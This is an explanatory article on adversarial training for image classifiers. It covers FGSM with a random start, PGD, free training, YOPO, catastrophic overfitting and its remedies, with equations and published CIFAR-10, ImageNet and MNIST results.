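# "Fast is Better than Free": adversarial training with single-step attacks and a random start

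## Adversarial training, its cost, and two earlier ways to reduce it

In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reported that an image classifier can learn to withstand strong attacks by training against a very weak one that takes little compute, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), as long as each attack starts from a random point. With two standard speed-ups, training took 6 minutes on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and 12 hours on ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs in a thousand classes.

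The claim contradicted the prevailing view. Researchers had largely given up on FGSM training by 2017, and in 2019 two groups were instead looking for ways to train against a stronger attack with less computation.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every network and image they tried, and the altered images looked almost the same as the originals. AlexNet labelled every altered image in one set an ostrich. Random noise does far less damage. A network still classified about half of a set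 of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits.

The perturbation limit, ε, is usually a cap on how much any single pixel value may change. For CIFAR-10 it is typically 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The ImageNet experiments relevant here mostly use 2/255 or 4/255.

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made afresh against its current weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, and nearly everyone since has used their formula:

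$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is the perturbation. L is the loss, which rises as the network puts less probability on the correct label. The condition under the "max" limits δ to changes of at most ε in each pixel value. The attacker solves the inner problem, the maximum, by finding the allowed δ that gives the highest loss. The outer problem is to choose weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low, which is the trainer's task.

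If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no allowed change to that image fools the network, even one found by a future attack. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network. An attack finds a harmful perturbation that may not be the worst one, so every method of adversarial training involves a choice about how hard to search.

Once the search has produced a δ, the trainer treats x + δ as a normal training image and updates the weights to lower the loss on it. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this update also lowers the worst-case loss if δ is the true maximiser and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

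### One step or many

The search that Szegedy and colleagues ran was slow, because it solved a separate optimisation problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single gradient computation. They argued that networks behave almost linearly around a given input. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, each pixel would contribute to it independently, and the worst allowed change would move every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

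$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This method is FGSM. The same reasoning suggests why such small changes have a large effect, because each pixel adds very little, but an image has thousands of pixel values and the changes all push the loss in the same direction. FGSM finds the true worst case for a linear model such as logistic regression, but for a deep network it extrapolates from the slope of the loss at one point.

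Projected gradient descent (PGD) measures the slope repeatedly. It takes a small step, clips the result back inside the limit, and computes the gradient again from the new position:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)),\ -\epsilon,\ \epsilon\big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and PGD-K denotes the attack with K such steps. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. The steps add up to 14/255, so the change to a pixel can reach the limit with steps left to reverse direction.

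It is hard to know how close PGD comes to the true maximum, but Mądry and colleagues offered indirect evidence. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that there might be isolated perturbations with much higher loss that such attacks do not find.

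### Why researchers gave up on FGSM training

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples from the start. Their loss counted each clean image and its FGSM version equally, and they regenerated the FGSM versions as the network's weights changed. On handwritten digits, the share of FGSM examples that fooled the network fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though this test used the same attack as the training.

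In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried other attacks on ImageNet classifiers. They trained a network on a close relative of FGSM that takes a single step toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At a limit of 8/255, the trained network classified 74.5% of the one-step examples correctly, not far below its accuracy on clean images. When the same attack took many small steps, accuracy fell to 3.0%. A network with no adversarial training scored 1.8%, so the training gave almost no protection against the multi-step attack.

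They also found that networks trained on FGSM examples scored higher on FGSM examples than on clean images, an effect they called label leaking. They argued that FGSM uses the correct label to build the perturbation in such a simple and predictable way that the network can learn to recover the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose output is more varied.

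Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure on CIFAR-10, where networks trained on FGSM examples with a limit of 8/255 had no resistance to PGD. They added that at small limits the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same perturbation as PGD, which makes it a reasonable attack to train on. On this account, FGSM training starts to fail when the limit is large enough for the loss to curve within it.

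In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Florian Tramèr and colleagues explained how training can fail unnoticed when FGSM stands in for the inner maximum. A flexible network can reach a low training loss by becoming robust, but it can also do so by distorting its loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image points in a harmless direction. FGSM then produces weak examples, even though much more damaging perturbations remain within the limit. Tramèr and colleagues called this second solution a "degenerate" minimum. As evidence that it occurs in practice, they showed that even networks with no defence could easily classify one-step examples built from networks trained with FGSM.

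Multi-step training also failed at first. Kurakin and colleagues tried training on iterative examples too, but gained no robustness despite the large amount of computation, and guessed that much larger networks might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues then got it to work on CIFAR-10 with a network ten times wider than the standard one. Two years later, in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) treated it as largely settled that training on single-step attacks, even with a random start, protects only against single-step attacks.

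### What multi-step training costs

Training compute can be measured in passes, where one pass is a forward and a backward computation through the whole network. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch of images, to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. PGD-K training needs K passes to build the adversarial examples, since each step requires a new gradient, and one more to update the weights. The total is K+1 passes per batch, or 8 for PGD-7. FGSM training needs 2 because it builds the adversarial examples in a single step.

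Shafahi and colleagues count PGD training with K steps as K+1 times the computation of ordinary training. Wong and colleagues count it as K times, which leaves out the pass for the weight update, although they include that pass when they count FGSM training as double. The omission makes little difference for seven steps, but for one step it would make adversarial training appear to take no more computation than ordinary training, when it takes twice as much.

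The eightfold increase in computation made PGD-7 training slow on CIFAR-10, where a large network took about four days on one graphics processor, and nearly prohibitive on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues cite one group that used 128 processors to train on ImageNet against a 30-step attack, which required 31 times the computation of ordinary training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) still describes PGD training as the de facto standard and as scaling poorly to large datasets and networks. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists the computation needed for multi-step examples as a major limitation.

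### Free adversarial training

PGD training throws a lot away. A backward pass works from the loss back through the layers toward the input, and on the way it can produce the gradient for the weights as well as the gradient for the pixels. PGD-K keeps only the pixel gradient from its first K passes and only the weight gradient from the last. Shafahi and colleagues proposed using both from every pass. The method begins with a perturbation δ of zero and then, for each batch:

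1. Add the current δ to the images and run one forward and backward pass.
2. Take from that pass the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels.
3. Update the weights in the ordinary way.
4. Move δ by ε in the direction of the sign of the pixel gradient, and clip it to the limit.
5. Go back to the start with the same images, until the batch has had m passes. Then load the next batch and keep δ as it stands.

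The pixel gradient costs almost nothing extra, because the backward pass has already done the work down to the first layer and needs only to go one layer further. (The trick has other uses. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, take the pixel gradient from the weight-update pass to adjust the size of later attack steps.)

Without step 5, the method would be no stronger than single-step training, because one pass yields one attack step. Replaying the batch m times gives each image a sequence of steps, as PGD does. To offset the replays, Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs, or sweeps through the training data, by m. Their ImageNet recipe, with m = 4 and a nominal 92 epochs, sweeps through the data only 23 times. The method is called "free" because it uses the same total number of passes as 92 epochs of ordinary training.

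Unlike PGD, which keeps the weights fixed during an attack, free training updates them after every attack step, so each step relies on a gradient from weights that are one update old. Because δ carries over between batches, the first of the m updates on each new batch uses a perturbation built for different images. The steps are also coarse, since δ starts at zero and every step has the full length ε, so the change to any pixel is always −ε, 0 or +ε.

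A larger m gives each image more attack steps and reduces the share of updates that use a leftover perturbation, but it also means fewer sweeps through the data and longer runs of consecutive updates on the same few images. Shafahi and colleagues worried that this could cause forgetting. If all the informative images of one class fell in the first few batches, the network would spend most of the epoch without seeing them. To isolate the effect of replay, they trained networks with replay but no attack. Small values of m hardly lowered clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), but large values lowered it drastically. At m = 16, clean accuracy was still higher than that of a PGD-7 network, which suggests that the loss from moderate replay is acceptable.

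With the attack switched on, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell steadily from 91% at m = 2 to 84% at m = 10. Robust accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under attack, rose until m = 8 and then levelled off. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 2/255, the best value was m = 4. So m needs tuning for each dataset, but a fairly wide range of values works. The method is still in use, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it for all its adversarially trained models.

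### YOPO

*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), written at the same time, reduces computation in a different way. Its method, YOPO, keeps many attack steps but runs most of them through only the first layer of the network.

Write the network as a first layer f₀ followed by everything else. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation is a product of two factors:

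$$\nabla_\delta L = p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta), \qquad p = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_0}$$

The factor p is the gradient that arrives at the output of the first layer after travelling back through all the later ones. Computing it takes a full pass. The other factor involves one layer and is very cheap. PGD recomputes both at every step. YOPO-m-n computes p once, freezes it, and takes n steps of the form

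$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\, p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta)$$

while keeping δ inside the limit. It then refreshes p with another full pass, takes n more cheap steps, and so on until it has done this m times. The weight gradients from the m rounds are added together, and the weights move once, at the end of the batch.

YOPO therefore takes m × n attack steps with m full passes. For example, YOPO-5-2 takes ten steps, like PGD-10, but uses 5 full passes instead of 11. (Read strictly, the published formula requires m + 1 full passes, because computing the weight gradient at the final perturbation takes another pass.) In practice, Zhang and colleagues found that m × n has to be slightly larger than the number of PGD steps it replaces.

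The justification comes from optimal control, the theory of how best to steer a process that unfolds over time. Zhang and colleagues treat the layers as moments in time and training as a game between two players, one choosing the weights and the other the perturbation. Pontryagin's maximum principle, from optimal control, gives conditions that any optimal solution must satisfy, one for each layer. The perturbation enters the network only at the input, so it appears only in the first layer's condition and is coupled only to that layer's weights. The later layers still affect the choice of perturbation, but only through p.

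The weak point of freezing p is that the principle does not guarantee p stays accurate as δ changes. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) gave the first convergence analysis of the method and showed that the gap between the frozen p and the true one is at most proportional to α(n − 1). Its bound on the overall error has one term that shrinks as the total number of steps m × n grows and another that grows with (n − 1)². For a fixed number of full passes, extra steps with p frozen therefore help up to a point and then do harm, and the paper's experiments showed the same pattern. The proof assumes a smoothness that rules out ReLU, the activation function in most image classifiers, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular choice of n.

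The formula implies another limitation. If the first layer is a plain convolution, which is linear, its derivative is the same everywhere. With p frozen as well, all n steps after each full pass point the same way and amount to one step n times as long, clipped at the perturbation limit. Only the m full passes can then change the direction.

Per visit to a batch, the methods compare as follows:

| Training method | Full passes | Attack steps | Weight updates |
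|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 5 | 15, through the first layer only | 1 |

With m = 8, free training makes one eighth as many passes over the data, which brings its total computation back down to that of ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues remark that free training is essentially YOPO-m-1. With n = 1 there is one attack step for each full pass, so nothing stays frozen and both methods use the exact gradient. The difference they point to is that free training updates the weights after every pass, while YOPO waits until it has finished with the batch. They chose to wait because of momentum, the running average of past gradients that most optimisers add to each update. They warn that overfitting becomes a serious problem if this average builds up over several versions of the same few images.

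## How the method works: random start, step size and a short schedule

Free adversarial training uses FGSM steps of full length ε, yet its networks withstand PGD and networks trained with plain FGSM do not. Wong and colleagues attributed this difference to the starting point. Plain FGSM training starts every attack at the clean image, while free training starts each step from the perturbation left by the previous pass.

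The perturbation carried over from one batch does not correspond to the images in the next, as *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) points out. Wong and colleagues saw little reason for it to be a good starting point, and guessed that it helps simply because it is not zero. If so, random noise should also work, without replaying batches.

The guess doesn't account for the fact that, with m replays, m − 1 of the m steps on a batch start from a perturbation built for the same images. This makes free training look more like a multi-step attack than like FGSM. The argument was therefore only suggestive, and the case for the method depends on the experiments.

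### The algorithm

For each batch, the method goes as follows:

1. Draw a random perturbation η, choosing each pixel's change independently and uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Run a forward and backward pass on the perturbed images to get the gradient for the pixels.
3. Move each pixel by the step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip the total change to each pixel back inside the limit.
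5. Run a second forward and backward pass on the result and update the weights.

Steps 1 to 4 in one formula:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)),\ -\epsilon,\ \epsilon\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$$

Only steps 2 and 5 take noticeable computation, so each batch needs 2 passes, the same as in plain FGSM training. That is one more pass per weight update than free training needs, but every update uses a perturbation computed for the current images and weights.

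### What happens to one pixel

Suppose ε = 8 and α = 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, and a pixel has a positive gradient, meaning that raising its value raises the loss. The step adds 10 to the pixel's random starting change. A start of −3 ends at 7, which is within the limit, while a start of +1 reaches 11 and is clipped to 8. The lowest start, −8, ends at 2, so every such pixel ends between 2 and 8, and five in eight end exactly at 8.

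The typical change (root mean square) is about 7, slightly less than plain FGSM's 8. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that this reduction is the main reason the random start helps.

With α = 16, a start of −8 ends at 8, and every other start overshoots and gets clipped to 8. All pixels finish on the boundary, at −8 or +8, just as in plain FGSM. The random start then affects the final perturbation only by changing where the attack computes the gradient. With a small step, the noise can partly cancel the attack. For example, with α = 4, a start of −7 ends at −3, on the side where the loss is lower.

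### Testing the start and the step size

Wong and colleagues tested these variants on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small 18-layer network. They trained each version for 30 epochs and averaged three runs. They evaluated the networks against PGD with 50 steps of 2/255 and 10 random restarts, counting an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly on every restart.

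| Starting perturbation | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| From the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The first three rows support the guess. Replacing the zero initialization with a perturbation left over from unrelated images raises robust accuracy from 0% to 42%, and random noise does slightly better. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so someone who tracked only clean accuracy would not notice that the first network has no robustness.

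Wong and colleagues concluded that the method succeeds mainly because it uses a non-zero start, whatever its exact form. The last row limits that conclusion, because its attacks also start from random noise, but the long step pushes every pixel to the boundary and robust accuracy is again 0.00%. Measuring the gradient at a random point is therefore not enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse during training that caused both zeros.

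"Fast is Better than Free" also tests step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255. Robust accuracy increased with step size up to 10/255, or 1.25 times ε, which the paper recommends. Above 11/255, robust accuracy was zero. The best step size is very close to the point of failure, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use the method on another dataset or network.

The result replicates at the recommended setting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 45.60 ± 0.19% accuracy over five runs against an equally strong attack, though they stopped training early if the network began to collapse.

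Later researchers tried other starting perturbations. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) returned to reusing old ones, and tested the previous batch's perturbation, each image's own perturbation from the previous epoch, and a running combination from all earlier epochs. N-FGSM, which Pan and Yao describe as an extension of the random start, draws noise from a range wider than ε and adjusts the step size to match.

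### The earlier random start

Tramèr and colleagues put a random step before FGSM earlier than Wong and colleagues did. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* proposed this method, R+FGSM, mainly as an attack. The gradient of an FGSM-trained network is misleading at the clean image, so R+FGSM first takes a small random step away from it. Adding the random step to a single-step attack raised the error rate of one adversarially trained ImageNet network from 26.6% to 64.8%.

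They also trained a network on R+FGSM examples, using MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. After 100 epochs the network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

Both methods take a single gradient step from a random start, but they choose the start and the step size differently. R+FGSM moves each pixel up or down by ε/2 at random, then by another ε/2 along the sign of the gradient. The two moves either add up or cancel out, so each pixel changes by −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong and colleagues instead draw the start from the whole range between −ε and +ε and take a step of at least ε.

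To find out which change mattered, "Fast is Better than Free" trained MNIST networks with every combination of the two starts and two step sizes, using ten random seeds for each. The attack could perturb each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Random start | Gradient step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 or +0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| −0.15 or +0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
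| Uniform, −0.30 to +0.30 | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Uniform, −0.30 to +0.30 | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The uniform start accounts for most of the improvement. The longer step doesn't help with the old start, but it adds another 13 points with the new one. The R+FGSM results have a standard deviation larger than their mean, which implies that some runs ended with almost no robustness and others with a good deal. A researcher who trained only one or two networks could have concluded either that random starts work or that they don't. The last combination gave nearly the same result every time.

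### Was the robustness real?

Earlier networks had learned to defeat FGSM without becoming robust, and these networks might have done the same to PGD. Running more attacks could not rule this out, because an untried attack might still succeed.

Exact verification can. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, described a verifier that, given enough time, returns one of two answers for each image: an adversarial example within the limit, or a proof that none exists. It relies on the fact that a network of ReLUs is made of linear pieces. A ReLU passes on its input z if z is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If z can range from l (negative) to u (positive) as the image varies within the limit, then linear constraints and one yes-or-no variable a describe the output y exactly:

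$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l\,(1-a), \quad a \in \{0,1\}$$

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and setting a = 1 forces y = z. Once every layer is written this way, a solver searches for an allowed perturbation that gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct one. If the constraints have no solution, no attack using an allowed perturbation can succeed on that image.

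An attack can greatly underestimate how often a network can be fooled. For one MNIST network at a perturbation limit of 0.4, Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD fooled the network on 39.22% of images, but they proved that the true figure was 48.98%.

Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks at a limit of 0.3, one using FGSM with a random start and the other using 40-step PGD, and verified both at 0.1. The solver proved that the FGSM network was robust on 96.8% of test images and the PGD network on 96.7%. Under attack at 0.1, they scored 97.53% and 97.66%. If FGSM training had produced a network with weaknesses that PGD couldn't find, its proven figure should have been far below its figure under attack. The gap was about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 1 for the PGD network.

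This is strong evidence, but for an easy case, because the verified limit of 0.1 was a third of the one used in training. At 0.3, where the FGSM network scored 88.77% under attack and the PGD network 89.90%, the verification problem was too large to solve in a reasonable time. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD misses more adversarial examples as the limit grows, so the close agreement at 0.1 may not hold at 0.3.

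MNIST is also unusual because most of its pixels are almost pure black or white. Tramèr and colleagues showed that rounding every pixel to black or white, with no adversarial training, keeps the error to at most 11.4% under an iterative attack with a perturbation limit of 0.3.

Going further is hard because many ReLUs could be either on or off within the limit. The verifier needs a yes-or-no variable for each of these "unstable" ReLUs, and its worst-case running time grows exponentially with their number, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). A larger limit makes more ReLUs unstable. Adversarial training also produces more unstable ReLUs than training designed for verification. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture as the ones Wong and colleagues verified. The one trained against PGD had 546 unstable ReLUs per image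 on average and took 136 seconds to check. The other, trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the loss, had 121 and took 3.5 seconds.

Tjeng and colleagues verified a CIFAR-10 network with over 100,000 ReLUs at 8/255 for nearly all test images, but it too was trained with provable bounds, and it misclassified 73% of unaltered images. Wong and colleagues could not verify their own CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, so the robustness figures for those networks come only from attacks.

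### Shortening the schedule

The random start makes a single-step attack usable. Wong and colleagues also borrowed techniques from DAWNBench, a Stanford competition to train networks to a fixed accuracy as quickly or cheaply as possible, to reach training times of 6 minutes and 12 hours. The best time for ImageNet fell from more than ten days to half an hour during the competition's first round, as Petrik (2018) reported in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, although much of the speedup came from better hardware.

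The cyclic learning rate reduces the number of epochs needed for training. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. A conventional schedule holds it constant for many epochs and then cuts it to a tenth, often two or three times. The cyclic schedule raises it linearly from zero to a high peak and then lowers it back to zero, once over the whole of training. Wong and colleagues chose the highest peak they could use without making the training loss diverge, which was 0.2 for FGSM and PGD training and 0.04 for free training.

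Smith and Topin (2017) had shown in *Super-Convergence* that a cyclic learning rate can greatly shorten ordinary training. A 56-layer network reached 92.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 updates, whereas the conventional schedule needed about 80,000 to reach 91.2%. They argue that large learning rates regularise training by discouraging the network from fitting chance patterns in the training data, so other regularisation must be reduced to compensate. With the cyclic schedule, FGSM training reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 15 epochs.

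Mixed precision makes each pass faster. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, store weights, activations and gradients as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit. This roughly halves memory use, and the graphics processors of the time could do 16-bit arithmetic two to eight times as fast. Very small weight updates can round to zero, so the method keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and adds the updates to that. Where gradients are also too small for the format, it multiplies the loss by a constant before the backward pass and divides the weight gradients by the same constant afterwards. Accuracy did not drop in their ImageNet tests. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, mixed precision cut ImageNet training time by about 17% with FGSM and about a quarter with free training.

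Training on ImageNet also started with smaller images. Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, explains that a network can learn roughly what cats and dogs look like from small images and needs large ones only later, to tell breeds apart. Wong and colleagues trained for six epochs on images resized to 160 pixels, six at 352 pixels and three on whole images. An epoch took about 20 minutes in the first phase and 96 in the last. At the final pace, all 15 epochs would have taken 24 hours, so resizing saved about half the time.

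A smaller trick was to apply no weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Howard had cut training by a couple of epochs this way in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (2018).

None of these techniques depends on FGSM. In the notes to their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Fast adversarial training using FGSM*, Wong and colleagues recommend the cyclic rate and mixed precision to people who still prefer PGD, since together they cut PGD training on CIFAR-10 from about three and a half days to just over an hour. A short schedule may also help keep FGSM training from collapsing, which, according to the same notes, can result from long training or fine-tuning at very small learning rates.

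## Catastrophic overfitting: how single-step training fails, and why

The networks that ended with 0.00% robust accuracy had been reasonably robust for much of their training. Wong and colleagues plotted the learning curves of plain FGSM training, with a zero start at 8/255, and found that the network lost all resistance to PGD within a couple of epochs. They called this catastrophic overfitting. The network has overfitted to the FGSM attack rather than memorised its training data, since its accuracy under PGD falls to zero on the training images too.

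Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured one such collapse. Around epoch 23 of 30, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The sudden change is puzzling because FGSM had been a nearly perfect substitute for PGD until then, with the average loss under PGD never exceeding 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM.

### Early stopping

The drop is so large that it is easy to detect. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues attacked one batch of 128 training images with 5-step PGD. If accuracy on that batch had suddenly fallen, they stopped training and kept the network from before the drop. With this early stopping, the zero start reached 38.86% robust accuracy, and the random start with a step of 16/255 reached 40.38%.

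The rescued networks classify only about 71% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84% for the recommended setting. Judging by the training times, these runs stopped roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through, before the cyclic schedule had lowered the learning rate, so the networks were probably also undertrained.

### The diversity explanation

Wong and colleagues attributed the failure to the limited variety of perturbations used in training. Plain FGSM changes pixels by exactly ε, and the older random-start method, R+FGSM, changes them by −ε, 0 or +ε. They argued that a network trained on only these few values learns a decision boundary that doesn't hold between them, so training perturbations need to span the whole allowed region. As evidence, they ran PGD on a robust network and a collapsed one. Most pixel changes ended near −ε or +ε on the robust network, while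 more ended in between on the collapsed one.

This shows where a collapsed network is weak, but not why it collapsed. Free adversarial training also moves each pixel by only −ε, 0 or +ε, yet it produces robust networks at 8/255. A uniform random start supplies values in between at any ε, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it only postpones the failure to larger ε. With the recommended step of 1.25ε, the random start raised the largest workable ε on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255.

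They also tested the explanation directly by modifying PGD-10 training. After each attack, they pushed every pixel's change out to −ε or +ε. Over five runs at ε = 8/255, the modified training reached 50.64 ± 0.23% robust accuracy, and ordinary PGD-10 training reached 50.48 ± 0.20%. A network can therefore become robust across the whole region by training only at its corners, as long as the attack takes several steps to find a damaging corner. Varied perturbations could still help when the attack has only one step.

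### Smaller perturbations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps by shrinking the perturbation. FGSM ignores the curvature of the loss, and the resulting error grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length. A smaller perturbation therefore keeps FGSM closer to the true worst case.

The size of the reduction follows from a short calculation. Take a pixel with a positive gradient and a step size α between ε and 2ε. The starting change is uniform between −ε and ε, so after the step it is uniform between α − ε and α + ε, with density 1/(2ε). A share α/(2ε) of these values lies above ε. Clipping returns them to ε, so each contributes ε² to the mean square. The remaining values z lie between α − ε and ε and stay as they are. Adding the two parts gives

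$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \frac{\alpha}{2\epsilon}\,\epsilon^2 + \frac{1}{2\epsilon}\int_{\alpha-\epsilon}^{\epsilon} z^2\,dz = \frac{\alpha\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^3 - (\alpha-\epsilon)^3}{6\epsilon}$$

By symmetry, the result is the same for a negative gradient. The calculation assumes that a pixel's starting noise does not affect the sign of its gradient. The square root is 0.82ε for α = ε, 0.89ε for α = 1.25ε and exactly ε for α = 2ε, where training collapses and the perturbation is as large as plain FGSM's.

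If the benefit of a random start comes from the size of the perturbations, plain FGSM with a shorter step should work as well. Since 0.89 × 8 is about 7, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a zero start and a step of 7/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.35 ± 0.48%, compared with 45.60 ± 0.19% for the random start and 36.35 ± 1.74% for a zero start with the full step. All three versions used early stopping. Randomness is therefore unnecessary, at least at this limit. But a shorter step trains the network on weaker perturbations than it will face, which leaves it less robust than PGD training does at larger limits.

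### Gradient alignment

Shrinking the perturbation works around the curvature of the loss, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to prevent it. They measured the curvature by comparing the pixel gradient at a clean image with the gradient at a random point within the limit. The cosine of the angle between the two, which they call gradient alignment, is 1 if the loss is linear in that region. If it is near 0, the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to the rest of the region. In the collapse at epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

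Catastrophic overfitting also occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, trained with perturbations of up to 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, so even slight noise in the image switched many ReLUs on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Catastrophic overfitting therefore doesn't require a deep network, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for it in deep ones.

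Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The noise η is uniform within the limit, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, FGSM training from a zero start did not collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a limit of 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. Because preserving alignment prevented the collapse, this is better evidence than the measurements alone that losing alignment helps cause it. But the penalty is computed from gradients, so reducing it requires differentiating through a gradient computation. Training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone, which removes much of the speed advantage over multi-step training.

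### More noise and no clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a cheaper remedy that is hard to square with the idea that smaller perturbations explain the benefit. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the training image and not as part of the attack. It goes as follows:

1. Add uniform noise between −k and k to each pixel, with k = 2ε by default.
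2. Compute the gradient at the noisy image.
3. Move each pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Train on the result without clipping it back to the limit around the clean image.

Clipping would cancel part of the attack step whenever the noise had already reached the perturbation limit. Without clipping, the attack always takes its full step, and a pixel can end up as far as 3ε from its clean value. Training still takes 2 passes per batch.

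de Jorge and colleagues trained and tested several methods at a range of limits on CIFAR-10, using 50-step PGD with 10 restarts for the tests. Robust accuracy, averaged over three runs, was:

| Training method | ε = 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 56.33% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 54.87% | 46.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
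| Free, m = 8 | 53.18% | 46.03% | 39.87% | 22.99% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 56.27% | 48.14% | 40.75% | 34.51% | 26.64% |
| N-FGSM | 56.62% | 48.12% | 41.56% | 36.43% | 27.67% |

At 6/255, where training does not collapse, the zero start does slightly better than the random start, as expected if the random start weakens the attack.

N-FGSM's perturbations are much larger than plain FGSM's. Its uniform noise has a mean square of k²/3, and the step adds α², for a total of 7ε²/3 at the default settings. The root-mean-square perturbation is therefore 1.53ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM and 0.89ε for the recommended random start. If large perturbations caused the collapse, N-FGSM should collapse before the other two.

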